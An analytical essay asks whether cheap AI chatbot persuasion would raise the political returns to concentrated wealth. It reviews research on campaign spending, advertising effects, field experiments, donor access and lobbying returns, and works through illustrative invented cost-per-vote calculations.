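# Does cheap AI persuasion raise the political returns to concentrated wealth?

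## How money becomes political influence, and where AI could change the rate

The political return to wealth is the influence a person or organisation gains by spending one more dollar. That influence can take the form of votes, policy or access, meaning the chance to put a case to a lawmaker or senior official in person. Political scientists have tried to measure this return for decades, mostly in the United States, where the law lets rich people spend without limit on elections. They have often found the return to be lower than people suppose.

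AI could change the rate at which money becomes political influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots shifted opinion more in typed conversations than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Running a chatbot also costs cents, while canvassers are paid by the hour. But the rich would not necessarily gain. If the expensive part of politics is getting people to listen, AI might persuade well without making influence much cheaper. Influence might also get cheaper for everyone, in which case it is unclear who would benefit most.

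### The routes from money to influence

Campaign spending is the most familiar route. It pays for advertising, staff and canvassers to influence voters. Donors can also use contributions to influence politicians. *Political Inequality*, a review of the research (Cagé 2023), separates donors who want a like-minded candidate to win from donors who want something from whoever holds office, such as a vote on a bill, pressure on a regulator or a meeting while a law is being drafted. Cagé says some donors want neither and simply enjoy taking part.

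Lobbying bypasses elections: a company or group pays people to make its case directly to lawmakers and officials. Issue campaigns work through the public, but focus on a policy rather than a candidate. *$1.4 billion in dark money* (Legum, 2026) gives the typical script: "Call Congressman Smith and tell him to stop raising your taxes."

Wealthy people can also gain political influence by owning media outlets, which lets them reach an audience without buying airtime. Darrell West, a political scientist interviewed for Brookings' *Can billionaires buy democracy?* (2025), pointed to rich individuals buying up major outlets, and Larcinese and Parmigiani, who study campaign giving, also count media control among the ways wealth shapes opinion. Controlling a widely used AI system may turn out to be more like owning a media outlet than like buying advertising.

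US law caps gifts to candidates and parties. In the 2026 elections, a person could give up to $3,500 per election to a candidate and up to $44,300 a year to a national party, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its uncoordinated spending for or against a candidate is called independent spending. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling and a lower-court decision that followed it removed most of the remaining limits. CBS News reported that MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, had raised about $300 million since the 2024 election, 96% of it from donors who gave $1 million or more.

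Groups of this sort now rival the candidates' own campaigns in size. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on 474 Senate and House races, while the candidates raised $3.33 billion, according to Semblen's tally of FEC filings in *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

### How few people supply the money

The most recent figures come from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports that 1% of donors gave 98% of the donations to outside groups in the 2026 cycle, and 100 individuals gave 64%. Elon Musk alone accounted for about $445 million, as much as 127,000 people would give if each gave one candidate the legal maximum. Legum, using a slightly different count, put Musk's total at $436 million, still more than the combined total of the ten largest donors in the 2018 midterms ($352 million).

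Those shares cover only outside groups, which exist largely to take big cheques, so they overstate how concentrated political giving is overall. Across all contributions in the 2024 federal elections, 300 billionaires and their immediate families gave 19%, or more than $3 billion, according to a *New York Times* analysis quoted by Political Wire (2026). The billionaires' share was 0.3% before the 2010 ruling. In Cagé's data, the longest series, the top 0.01% of the voting-age population (very roughly 25,000 people) gave 15.5% of campaign contributions in 1980 and 46.3% in 2018, far above the top 0.01%'s share of income.

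Cagé cites work by the political scientists Adam Bonica and Howard Rosenthal, who attribute the growth more to rising wealth at the top than to legal changes such as *Citizens United*. She also finds a milder version of the pattern in France, where donors may give a party no more than €7,500 a year. The best-paid tenth of French households earn 31.2% of income and make 51.5% of political donations. The American rules probably explain the size of the very largest gifts better than they explain the long-term trend.

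All the recent American figures are also incomplete. Legum found that $1.4 billion in the 2026 midterms came from non-profits that do not disclose their donors, so nobody can say for certain who the largest donor was.

Concentrated giving does not always produce concentrated influence. Much of Musk's money went to support Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race, and Paxton lost. The financier Jeff Yass was the top backer of Vivek Ramaswamy, who lost the Ohio governor's race by 52% to 45%. West argued in the Brookings piece that everyone else can still outvote the rich if they recognise what is happening.

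How rich people would respond to cheaper influence also depends on why they give. West describes politics as an investment, in which a gift of $5 million or $10 million is a bargain if it brings a company $100 million in tax cuts or other benefits. Larcinese and Parmigiani tested part of this by following donations after the 1986 Reagan tax cut, which left wealthy Americans with much more to spend. They found that the people who gained most gave more, to both parties in similar amounts, but could not detect a strategic motive. The money went disproportionately to candidates who were well connected or from privileged backgrounds, which suggested to them that donors give within their own social circles. A fall in the price of influence would lead investors to buy more of it, but may have little effect on people who give because friends asked.

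### Influence per dollar

To see where AI could matter, it helps to break the return into parts:

*influence per dollar = people exposed per dollar × effect per person exposed × political value of each change*

Exposure means getting a person to see a message or have a conversation. The effect is the percentage-point change in opinion or vote among the people exposed. The value of that change depends on where it happens, since one vote may matter a great deal on a divided committee but hardly at all in a safe seat.

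In an example with invented numbers, a campaign argues with voters by text message. For each voter who replies, it spends $10 on phone numbers and unanswered messages, and $20 on staff time for the conversation. Each exposure therefore costs $30, so a dollar buys one thirtieth of an exposure. If the conversation moves votes by 2 percentage points, the campaign pays $30 ÷ 0.02 = $1,500 per persuaded voter, a figure that combines the first two terms of the identity. For the third term, if the race is close enough that each extra vote adds one in 100,000 to the chance of winning, $1.5 million buys 1,000 votes and raises that chance by one percentage point.

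Now change the inputs.

| Situation | Cost of getting a reply | Cost of the conversation | Effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid staff | $10 | $20 | 2 points | $1,500 |
| AI replaces the staff | $10 | $0.10 | 2 points | $505 |
| The AI becomes free | $10 | $0 | 2 points | $500 |
| The AI costs $0.10 and is twice as persuasive | $10 | $0.10 | 4 points | $253 |
| Every campaign does it and voters stop replying | $40 | $0.10 | 2 points | $2,005 |

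Replacing the staff with AI cuts the cost by two thirds. After that, making AI cheaper saves almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining cost is for getting people's attention. More persuasive AI still helps. But if every campaign floods the same phones and replies become four times as expensive, persuasion ends up costing more than it did with human staff. Whether anything like this scenario in the last row will happen is an empirical question, but it is plausible because AI can increase the number of messages much more easily than the time people have to read them.

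Cheaper content affects the same term as cheaper conversation, and the size of the effect depends on the medium. A television campaign that spends most of its budget on airtime saves little when the script and footage become free. Lobbying has a similar limit. It targets few people, and persuading each one is worth a lot, so a better brief at a lower price could be valuable, but it does not give a senator more time to meet lobbyists.

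The example simplifies by assuming that each dollar is as effective as the last. Real campaigns reach the easiest voters first, so an extra dollar usually returns less than the average dollar, and the gap is probably largest for whoever has already spent the most.

### Absolute return and relative advantage

Suppose a rich campaign has $10 million and its rival has $1 million. If persuading one voter costs $1,500, the rich campaign wins over about 6,670 people and its rival about 670. If the cost falls to $505, they win over about 19,800 and 1,980. Each side now persuades roughly three times as many voters, but the rich campaign still persuades ten times as many as its rival. A tool that cuts everyone's costs by the same proportion therefore does not necessarily favour the rich.

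However, the gap in votes tripled, from 6,000 to nearly 18,000. This helps the richer side if the result depends on the net number of votes moved, but changes nothing if it depends on each side's share of the total persuasion.

Small differences in how much AI saves each campaign matter more. If only the rich campaign has the AI, the ratio rises from ten to one to about thirty to one. If only the poorer campaign has it, the ratio falls to a little over three to one. If both can use it but each must first spend $800,000 on data and engineering, the rich campaign has $9.2 million left for voters and its rival has $200,000, a ratio of 46 to one.

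AI can widen the rich side's lead when its rival relies on volunteers. Suppose the poorer side is a union whose members hold the conversations for free. The union pays only the $10 for each reply, so its $1 million already persuades 2,000 voters, and the rich side leads by about three to one. AI saves the union nothing, but it lets the rich side buy conversations for ten cents each, and the lead grows to ten to one. Organised labour has already lost ground as a source of money. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) found that labour had disappeared from the top 40 midterm donors since *Citizens United*, while the cryptocurrency industry surged.

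Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. A district has only so many voters who are open to persuasion, and the side with $10 million runs out of them first, after which its further spending changes few votes.

### Four rival answers

The discussion by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests four different answers to who will gain, though they make no prediction themselves. These answers can overlap. For example, an AI company might gain influence even while its customers' efforts cancel each other out.

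On the most pessimistic view about wealth, the best-funded users gain the most influence. Corporations, campaigns and governments already spend heavily to sway public opinion even though each message has little effect, and more persuasive AI would make that spending more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues add that because AI outperformed experts as well as amateurs, these actors could use it to replace their professional persuaders in text campaigns, not just to assist them. Unequal access to the best systems would strengthen this effect, but the argument can hold without it. If everyone has the same chatbot but reaching people still costs money, the side with more money can put its chatbot in front of more people.

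The gains might instead go to the firms that build and control the AI systems. These suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for and which they will refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that this control could concentrate influence even if all users had equal access. The influence-per-dollar identity describes this case poorly, because a supplier with hundreds of millions of users has already paid for the exposure through its ordinary business.

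AI may do little to change the rate at which money becomes political influence. Platforms and messaging services verify who may contact whom, so a persuasive system may never reach its targets. The number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness, so reach matters more for mass persuasion. Participants in the experiments were paid and spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation on political issues, and few campaigns can count on that. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-made, although Hackenburg and colleagues call the evidence for this weak, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

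Optimistically, cheap and widely available AI persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists catch up with better-funded rivals whose professional staff they could never afford to match. How far they catch up depends heavily on the third term of the identity. At the invented prices above, a tenants' group with $5,000 could persuade about ten voters instead of three. That makes no difference to a Senate race, but some local elections are decided by fewer votes.

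## What campaign spending buys in votes

Candidates who spend little almost never win. The Institute for Free Speech (2009), an advocacy group, looked at more than 5,000 challengers for the US House of Representatives between 1972 and 2006. About half spent less than $100,000, and only one of those won, in 1974. The same pattern would appear even if spending had no effect on votes, because donors like to back candidates who have a chance, such as a popular former mayor, and hopeless candidates therefore have little to spend.

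For incumbents, the bias is in the opposite direction. Safe incumbents barely need to campaign and threatened ones spend heavily, so incumbents who spend more tend to do worse. Jacobson's *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* analysed the 1972 and 1974 races and found that challengers' spending affected results much more than incumbents' spending did. Some of that gap may be real, since most challengers start out unknown. But the two biases would create a gap even if a dollar won as many votes for incumbents as for challengers.

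Raw comparisons across counties can greatly overstate the effect of campaign advertising. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) first made such a comparison and found that a lead of 100 television ads was associated with an extra 0.158 percentage points of the presidential vote. When they compared only similar neighbouring counties, the figure fell by almost nine tenths, to 0.018 points.

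Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, used rematches to get round the problem. Suppose a candidate's vote share depends on the fixed qualities of the two candidates and their district, on spending, and on luck. If the same two people meet twice, subtracting the first result from the second removes everything fixed:

*change in vote share = effect per dollar × change in spending + change in luck*

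The estimated effect of challenger spending was about a tenth of the size found in earlier studies. Levitt concluded that spending had an "extremely small impact" regardless of who spent the money, which suggests that much of the gap that earlier studies found between the effects of challenger and incumbent spending was an artefact. The method is limited because a challenger who has become more popular since the first contest will still attract both more money and more votes, and losers who run again are probably not typical challengers.

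### Experiments on real voters

Randomised experiments address the problem more directly, because voters are randomly assigned to hear from the campaign or not. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 earlier field experiments (randomised tests in people's ordinary surroundings) and added nine studies of their own.

Working America, a large canvassing organisation, helped run the new experiments. It recruited voters to an online survey covering dozens of political and social topics, so that few would connect the survey with the later visit. Canvassers then visited them with either a political pitch or an unrelated placebo message, and the organisation sent a second survey to everyone who had answered the door. Both groups contain only people the canvassers reached, so comparing them isolates the effect per person exposed.

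In the earlier studies, contact within two months of a general election moved votes by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaigns persuade about one in 800 voters they contact, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Phone calls and doorstep conversations did little better, with an estimated effect of 0.58 points and an interval from −0.50 to 1.66, even with the new studies included. The 2 points per conversation assumed for the invented texting campaign in the previous section is generous for a general election.

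The opposing campaign had no way of knowing which voters were in the treatment group, so a common explanation for such results, that the two sides' efforts cancel out, doesn't work here. Saturation is also a poor explanation for the canvassing results, since the great majority of these voters had no other persuasive visit. Incompetent canvassers are not the explanation either, since the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary.

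Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. By the end of a general election campaign, most voters have heard as much as they want to and choose by party. Without that cue, persuasion works better. Campaigns on ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy, moved votes by an average of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). The average for primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but the evidence is much weaker because the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4.

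Early contact can also raise support, but the gains may fade before the election. Television ads for Rick Perry, months before the 2006 election for Texas governor, raised support by about 5 points, but the effect faded within a week. A mail campaign in state legislative races gained 3 points early on. That gain had vanished by election time, and the same mailers sent late in the campaign had no detectable effect. A campaign that relies on message tests from spring could badly overestimate how many votes it will gain.

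Well-funded campaigns may be able to get around this. Working America used its early experiments to find out which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman estimate that in one state this produced 5.6 more presidential votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. They tracked contacted and uncontacted voters over time rather than assigning contact at random, and they warn that such exceptions could be flukes. They say that only campaigns with considerable resources and sophistication can do this.

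Testing advertisements is already common in close races. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) describe an archive of randomised survey experiments on campaign ads, run by the company Swayable, that covers every toss-up US Senate race in 2020 and 2022. If testing makes spending more effective, it favours whoever can afford to run the tests and act on the results.

### What television buys

Researchers can rarely randomise a national advertising campaign, but US broadcasting rules create something close to random assignment. Each county belongs to a media market, usually centred on a big city, and campaigns buy airtime for a whole market at once. Neighbouring counties in the same state can belong to different markets, so their residents can see very different numbers of ads. Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois, for example, are both rural, have about 22,000 people each and sit on opposite sides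 of a market boundary. Such counties make up so little of their markets that campaigns are unlikely to consider them when buying ads.

*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) applied this comparison to the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, using audience data to estimate how many ads people saw. When the average person saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin improved by about half a percentage point, and overall turnout barely changed.

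Sides and colleagues used the same kind of border comparison on more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, from president down to state treasurer. They also checked whether campaigns were simply advertising in places already moving their way, and found that future advertising did not predict past results. The effects of advertising grew steadily as the offices became more obscure.

| Office | Vote share gained from a 100-ad lead | Estimated cost per vote | Voters unable to place the candidates from liberal to conservative |
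|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 points | $365 | 15% |
| Senate | 0.038 points | $200 | 37% |
| Governor | 0.055 points | $125 | no figure |
| House | 0.084 points | no figure | 47% |
| State attorney general | 0.192 points | no figure | no figure |
| State treasurer | 0.352 points | no figure | no figure |

At these prices, a $2 million advertising lead in a Senate race is worth about 10,000 votes. The estimated effect for House races may overstate the value of the money, because a media market often extends well beyond one district, so candidates pay to reach people who cannot vote for them.

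The two television studies differ on how the ads work. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared registered voters living close to market boundaries and found that ads changed which party's supporters turned out. They calculate that this could explain most, if not all, of the ads' effect on the result. Sides and colleagues found no such turnout effect in their border counties and credit persuasion instead. Their strongest argument is that the effects in the table differ by office. A Democrat who turns out because of a presidential ad can also vote for the Democratic treasurer, so a turnout effect should be similar for every office. Both could be partly right, since turnout may matter more in presidential races, where few opinions are left to change. Chatbots have so far been shown to be good at changing opinions, so they could affect elections more if ads work mainly through persuasion.

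Spenkuch and Toniatti's television result conflicts less with Kalla and Broockman's average of roughly zero than it seems to. The result implies a quarter-point change in vote share. Kalla and Broockman's review contained only two television experiments close to a general election, and neither could have detected a change that small because both had margins of error of nearly 2 points or more.

### Single ads and whole digital campaigns

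Survey experiments, in which researchers recruit people and randomly assign them a message, can test many ads cheaply. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports experiments of this kind run throughout the 2016 presidential campaign. The researchers showed 34,000 people either a car insurance commercial or one or two of 49 real campaign ads. On average, the ads moved opinion of the targeted candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

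Coppock and colleagues found little evidence that matching the right message to the right audience makes ads much more persuasive than average, though many campaign professionals believe it does. Effects were similar for attack ads and positive ads, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Coppock and colleagues also point out that the same data could have produced a misleading literature. If journals had published only the results from weeks with statistically significant effects, readers would have seen a handful of striking effects, including one of more than 0.4 scale points (the value given in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*), and theorists would have tried to explain what was special about those ads.

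Even a survey effect of 0.7 points is far larger than the effect of a televised ad. In Spenkuch and Toniatti's data, ten more ads per person moved the margin by about 0.17 points, or less than 0.02 points per ad. The survey effect is a few dozen times as large, although it is too imprecise for an exact ratio. People in a survey have to watch the ad and answer questions straight afterwards, while television viewers may not be paying attention and have weeks to forget what they saw. The share of a survey effect that remains in ordinary life, called the field discount, may be very small for advertising.

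Field experiments draw the opposite complaint, that they often test only one mailing or a few ads, which is too little to measure the effect of a whole campaign. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a whole campaign in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states in 2020. It withheld the ads from a randomly chosen control group. The average person in the treatment group received 754 ads.

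Average turnout did not change. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. That 0.7-point gap is suggestive at best, because it barely reached statistical significance and the researchers had planned to divide voters by party registration, which turned out to be missing for 72% of them.

The experiment did not measure vote choice, so its results don't give a full cost per vote. But Acronym spent about $5.20 per person in the treatment group, and turnout shifted by an average of 0.35 percentage points among the two groups of leaners, so each helpful change in turnout cost roughly $1,500. Any voters who switched candidates would lower that figure. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) did measure votes, by precinct, and also found that randomised digital ads, seen 1.1 million times, had only a small effect on Democratic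 vote share.

### Why the price of a vote varies so much

Estimates of the price of a vote range from a few euros to more than a thousand dollars. *The Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche and Cagé 2018), a study of French elections from 1993 to 2014, is at the low end, with estimates of about €6 in legislative elections and €32 in municipal ones. It uses a change in the law that altered how much candidates could spend, for reasons unrelated to their popularity, to separate the effect of money from the effect of being a strong candidate. *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte 2020) applies a related method to French and British elections, using the fact that funding rules affect some candidates more than others.

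French law caps campaign spending, so the French figures probably describe the first money a campaign spends, when returns are highest. Spending in American Senate races goes far beyond that point. The effect of money also depends on the candidate. Leaflets are unlikely to win back voters who have ruled out a party, and in an earlier version of the work, limited to France, Bekkouche and Cagé found that money did much less for extreme-right candidates than for others.

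Some of the spread in these estimates comes from how the studies count votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate about $170 per persuaded voter in the 2008 presidential race, while Sides and colleagues estimate $365 for presidential elections, even though the two studies find almost the same effect per ad. Spenkuch and Toniatti count changes in the margin between the candidates, which shifts by two when a voter switches sides, whereas Sides and colleagues count votes gained by one candidate. Doubling the $170 to make the estimates comparable gives $340, which removes most of the difference.

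The cost per vote is also uncertain because calculating it means dividing by a very small effect. If a mailing costs $1 per voter, Kalla and Broockman's best guess of one vote per 800 voters implies a cost of $800 per vote, and their optimistic estimate implies $175. Their interval also includes zero, in which case no amount of money would buy a vote. Nearly all the uncertainty about the cost comes from a difference of less than half a percentage point in the effect.

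Estimates also vary with timing. A study that measures opinion the day after an ad airs will understate the cost per vote, because many of the votes it counts will be gone by election day. Sides and colleagues found that ads aired in September and October affected the result, but summer ads had no effect.

### Diminishing returns and unanswered money

The previous section suggested that the richer side would run out of persuadable voters first, but on television this seems to happen only after a great deal of advertising. Sides and colleagues found a nearly straight-line relationship between a candidate's advertising lead and vote share, and returns fell off only at very high volumes. Spenkuch and Toniatti also found roughly constant returns. They add that returns must eventually fall to zero because the number of voters is finite, but ordinary campaigns seem to stop well short of that point.

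The opponent's advertising usually limits the return on a campaign's own. In the average county during the last two months of a Senate race, the Democrat's side aired about 1,760 ads and the Republican's about 1,640. At the rate Sides and colleagues estimate across all counties, the combined effect was a gain of less than a tenth of a point for the Democrat. If the Republican's side had aired no ads, the Democrat's would have been worth about one point. Neither side can safely stop advertising, even though most of their spending cancels out.

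Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that television ads affected about 2.2 million voting decisions in the 2008 presidential race. Barack Obama's side advertised more than John McCain's, but cutting its advertising to McCain's level would have reduced Obama's winning margin by only a little over half a million votes. Opposing ads partly offset each other, so money tends to win more votes where one side isn't spending. A rich donor can buy a lead in a race that nobody else has noticed, but in a famous race the donation may only provoke the other side's donors to give more.

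Voters' ignorance has a similar effect. Someone who has never heard of either candidate for state treasurer has no opinion for an ad to overcome, and may hear nothing else about the race before voting. In an extreme example from one of Kalla and Broockman's experiments, canvassers in North Carolina in 2016 handed out leaflets about two other contests after talking to voters about the presidential and Senate races. The leaflets had no clear effect on the race for governor, but support for the endorsed candidate in a non-partisan state Supreme Court race rose by the equivalent of about 9 points. The estimate is imprecise and the real effect may be much smaller, but the leaflet appears to have had more effect than the conversations about the presidential candidates.

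In the French results, a municipal vote cost five times as much as a legislative one, so small elections are not always cheap. Local voters may know their mayor quite well, and what they already know probably affects the cost of a vote more than the size of the electorate does.

Small effects can still decide a close election. Without any advertising, three states would have gone to the other candidate in the 2000 presidential election, according to Gordon and Hartmann (2013). George W. Bush's campaign ran twice as many ads in Florida that year as Al Gore's. Spenkuch, interviewed by Pavlus in *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, estimated that Bush would have lost about 2% of the vote relative to Gore if the two had advertised equally there. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency. But rich donors can't easily know in advance which races will be that close.

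### The price AI has to beat

AI has to compete with what campaigns can already buy. Television advertising costs about $125 to $365 per extra vote, depending on the office. The $100 benchmark in some estimates of AI's costs is demanding because it is below that range. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite $100 to $200 per extra vote for turnout drives that use direct mail or commercial phone banks. Volunteers do the same work for $30 to $50 per vote, but campaigns can't recruit as many as they want.

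In the previous section's invented example, an AI conversation cost $10.10, almost all of it spent on getting the voter to reply. To match television, that conversation would have to move votes by 2.8 points in a presidential race, 5 points in a Senate race and 8 points in a race for governor, and the change would have to last until election day. Human callers and canvassers move votes by about 0.6 points late in a general election, if they have any effect. A chatbot would need to be nearly five times as persuasive as they are to match television even in the presidential race, where television costs the most per vote.

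A chatbot would need to achieve less to be worthwhile in ballot measure campaigns. If it only matched the 3.2-point average of past campaigns, it would win votes at about $310 each, and there is often no party label to limit its effect.

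## What contributions and lobbying buy in policy

In 1985, a subsidy for American sugar producers survived a vote in the House of Representatives by 267 to 146. The sugar industry had given about $192,000 in political contributions, and one economist estimated that without them the subsidy would have lost by 203 to 210. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years. Even after adjusting for inflation, $192,000 spent on television advertising would win only a few thousand votes, so influencing lawmakers directly seems a far better use of money than trying to win elections.

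*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) uses this case to illustrate a puzzle that the economist Gordon Tullock raised in 1972. An investor who could really turn $192,000 into $5 billion would invest more. Yet in 2000, when the federal government spent $2 trillion, candidates, parties and political groups raised only $3 billion. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million in a year when the government awarded $134 billion in defence contracts.

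Companies could legally have given much more. A political action committee (PAC), which pools voluntary donations from a company's managers or a union's members, could give a candidate up to $10,000 per election cycle. Only 4% of PAC contributions came close to that limit, and four in ten Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

### Four answers to the puzzle

Ansolabehere and colleagues think most donors give to politics much as they give to charity, because they care about it, find it exciting or have friends who ask, rather than as an investment. The average individual donor in 2000 gave about $115, which could hardly buy a favour. Even 94 top executives at 12 large corporations gave only 0.05% of their pay, close to the 0.04% of national income that went to campaigns overall. In governors' races from 1976 to 2000, spending grew roughly in proportion to personal income. If donors were buying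 favours, a bigger state budget should also have attracted more money, but the size of the budget made no difference after accounting for income.

This explains small donors better than large ones. It also led to the argument that no single lobby had much leverage over politicians, because in 2000 they could raise what they needed from millions of ordinary people. That argument is less convincing now that super PACs have given a few very large donors a much bigger role.

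Another possibility is that contributions don't buy much. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of how members of Congress vote. In about three quarters of the tests, PAC money had no statistically significant effect or was associated with less support for the donors' position. They then analyzed ratings from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that scores House members from 0 to 100 on how often they vote its way. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed the score by at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with their own record at other times, the effect of money disappeared.

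Contributions could also look small because interest groups may get much of their influence from contributions they threaten to make but never do. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) models a group that gives a candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses to help. She has as much reason to cooperate as if the group had offered her $12,000, but only the $2,000 appears in the records.

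Their evidence comes from House races between 1984 and 1990. PACs that gave to both parties very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, though they would often have done so if they were buying favours from one candidate at a time. They also gave mainly to candidates who won easily, whereas a group trying to swing elections would concentrate on close races. This support is indirect, since nobody observes the threats. But if the theory is right, wealth can matter without being spent, because only a donor with large reserves can make a large threat. Contribution limits used to keep such threats small, but they don't apply to super PACs.

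Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times what their PACs contributed to campaigns. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that contributions may gain a group's lobbyists access to legislators, but the lobbyists still have to make their case.

### Who comes to the meeting

Politicians tend to meet people they agree with, and those people also tend to be their donors, so a link between donations and meetings is weak evidence that donations buy access. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested the link with a randomised field experiment in the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked each of 191 House members, all from one party, to meet about a dozen local CREDO members.

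Everyone who had agreed to attend had given money to political campaigns. CREDO emailed the offices, telling a randomly chosen third that these people were "local campaign donors" and the rest that they were "local constituents". The emails were otherwise identical, and CREDO didn't say in any of them how much anyone had given or to whom.

| Most senior person who attended | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
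|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Describing people as donors had little or no effect on whether they got a meeting, but a large effect on whom they met. The differences in the second and third rows are very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for members of Congress alone is less certain, and the one in the last row could easily be due to chance. The exact ratios are uncertain because the numbers are small. Eight offices in the donor group sent the member or chief of staff, compared with three in the other group.

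The experiment probably understates what large donors get. A few words in an email are a weak signal compared with a cheque for $1 million and a personal relationship. But the experiment covered only one organisation and one bill, and some offices may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the issue. It also provides almost no evidence about effects on policy. Only nine members later co-sponsored the bill, in equal proportions from the two groups, and Kalla and Broockman consider that too few to draw conclusions.

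When officials spend half an hour with donors, they can't spend that time with anyone else, so giving some people more access leaves less for others.

### Do companies profit from their donations?

Energy companies gave nearly $1 million to Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, and once he took office, commentators suspected he was repaying them. The economist Jörg Spenkuch was not convinced, according to Kellogg Insight (2017), because Trump had supported the industry from the start and might have done the same without the money.

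*Quid Pro Quo? Corporate Returns to Campaign Contributions* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) compares companies' share prices after very close elections, where luck largely decides who wins. If politicians repay their donors, a company's shares should do better after a candidate it funded barely wins than after one barely loses. Across nearly 19,000 elections and 3,000 firms, the paper found no detectable difference. A second test used betting odds during Senate campaigns to check whether a company's shares rose as its candidate's chances improved, and the result was nearly the same.

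The result rules out an average benefit of more than 0.3% of a company's value when one more candidate it supported takes office. But for a company worth $50 billion, 0.3% is $150 million, so a $10,000 donation could be an excellent investment even if the benefit were too small for the study to detect. Fowler and colleagues accept this, but note that corporate PACs rely on donations from individual employees, and no employee, not even the chief executive, would gain enough personally to justify giving.

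*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey, 2013) finds a larger effect in close special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections. The gap between firms that backed the winner and firms that backed the loser was 1.7% to 6.8% of firm value. That is far above the limit in the larger study, but the larger study deserves more weight because it covers many more races and reaches the same result by two methods.

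Investors' reactions to campaign finance rulings also suggest that donations bring companies little. In *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda (2004) studied rulings that affected hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving and found no apparent effect on the share prices of the firms involved.

Benefits may be larger in particular areas. In *Political Influence and Government Investment*, Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2016) used close elections to study government contracts and found that politically connected firms won more and larger contracts, with weaker competition and looser oversight. Share prices also can't measure what billionaires gain from policies they want for ideological reasons.

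### Average and marginal returns to lobbying

The most famous estimate of the return to lobbying is 22,000%. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of no more than 5.25%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated that firms lobbying for this tax holiday gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent. One of them, the drug company Eli Lilly, disclosed spending $8.52 million on lobbying and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

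The $220 is an average, the total tax saved divided by the total spent on lobbying. It would be the return on one more dollar only if the tax holiday had no chance without lobbying and every dollar helped equally. But Congress was already looking for a tax cut to pass, because it was about to repeal an illegal export subsidy, which would free about $50 billion, and an election was coming. This lobbying also succeeded, and campaigns that fail return nothing. Mazza told the Monitor that nobody knows whether the return was typical.

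Dividing the value of a tax break by the money spent lobbying for it can greatly overstate the return on lobbying, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose firms spend $10 million lobbying for a tax break worth $2.2 billion, and it passes. The average return is $220 per dollar. But if the tax break had a 60% chance of passing without the lobbying and a 65% chance with it, the lobbying was worth 5% of $2.2 billion, or $110 million, which is $11 per dollar. If the most useful lobbying came first, another $1 million might have raised the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $2.2 million, or $2.20 per dollar.

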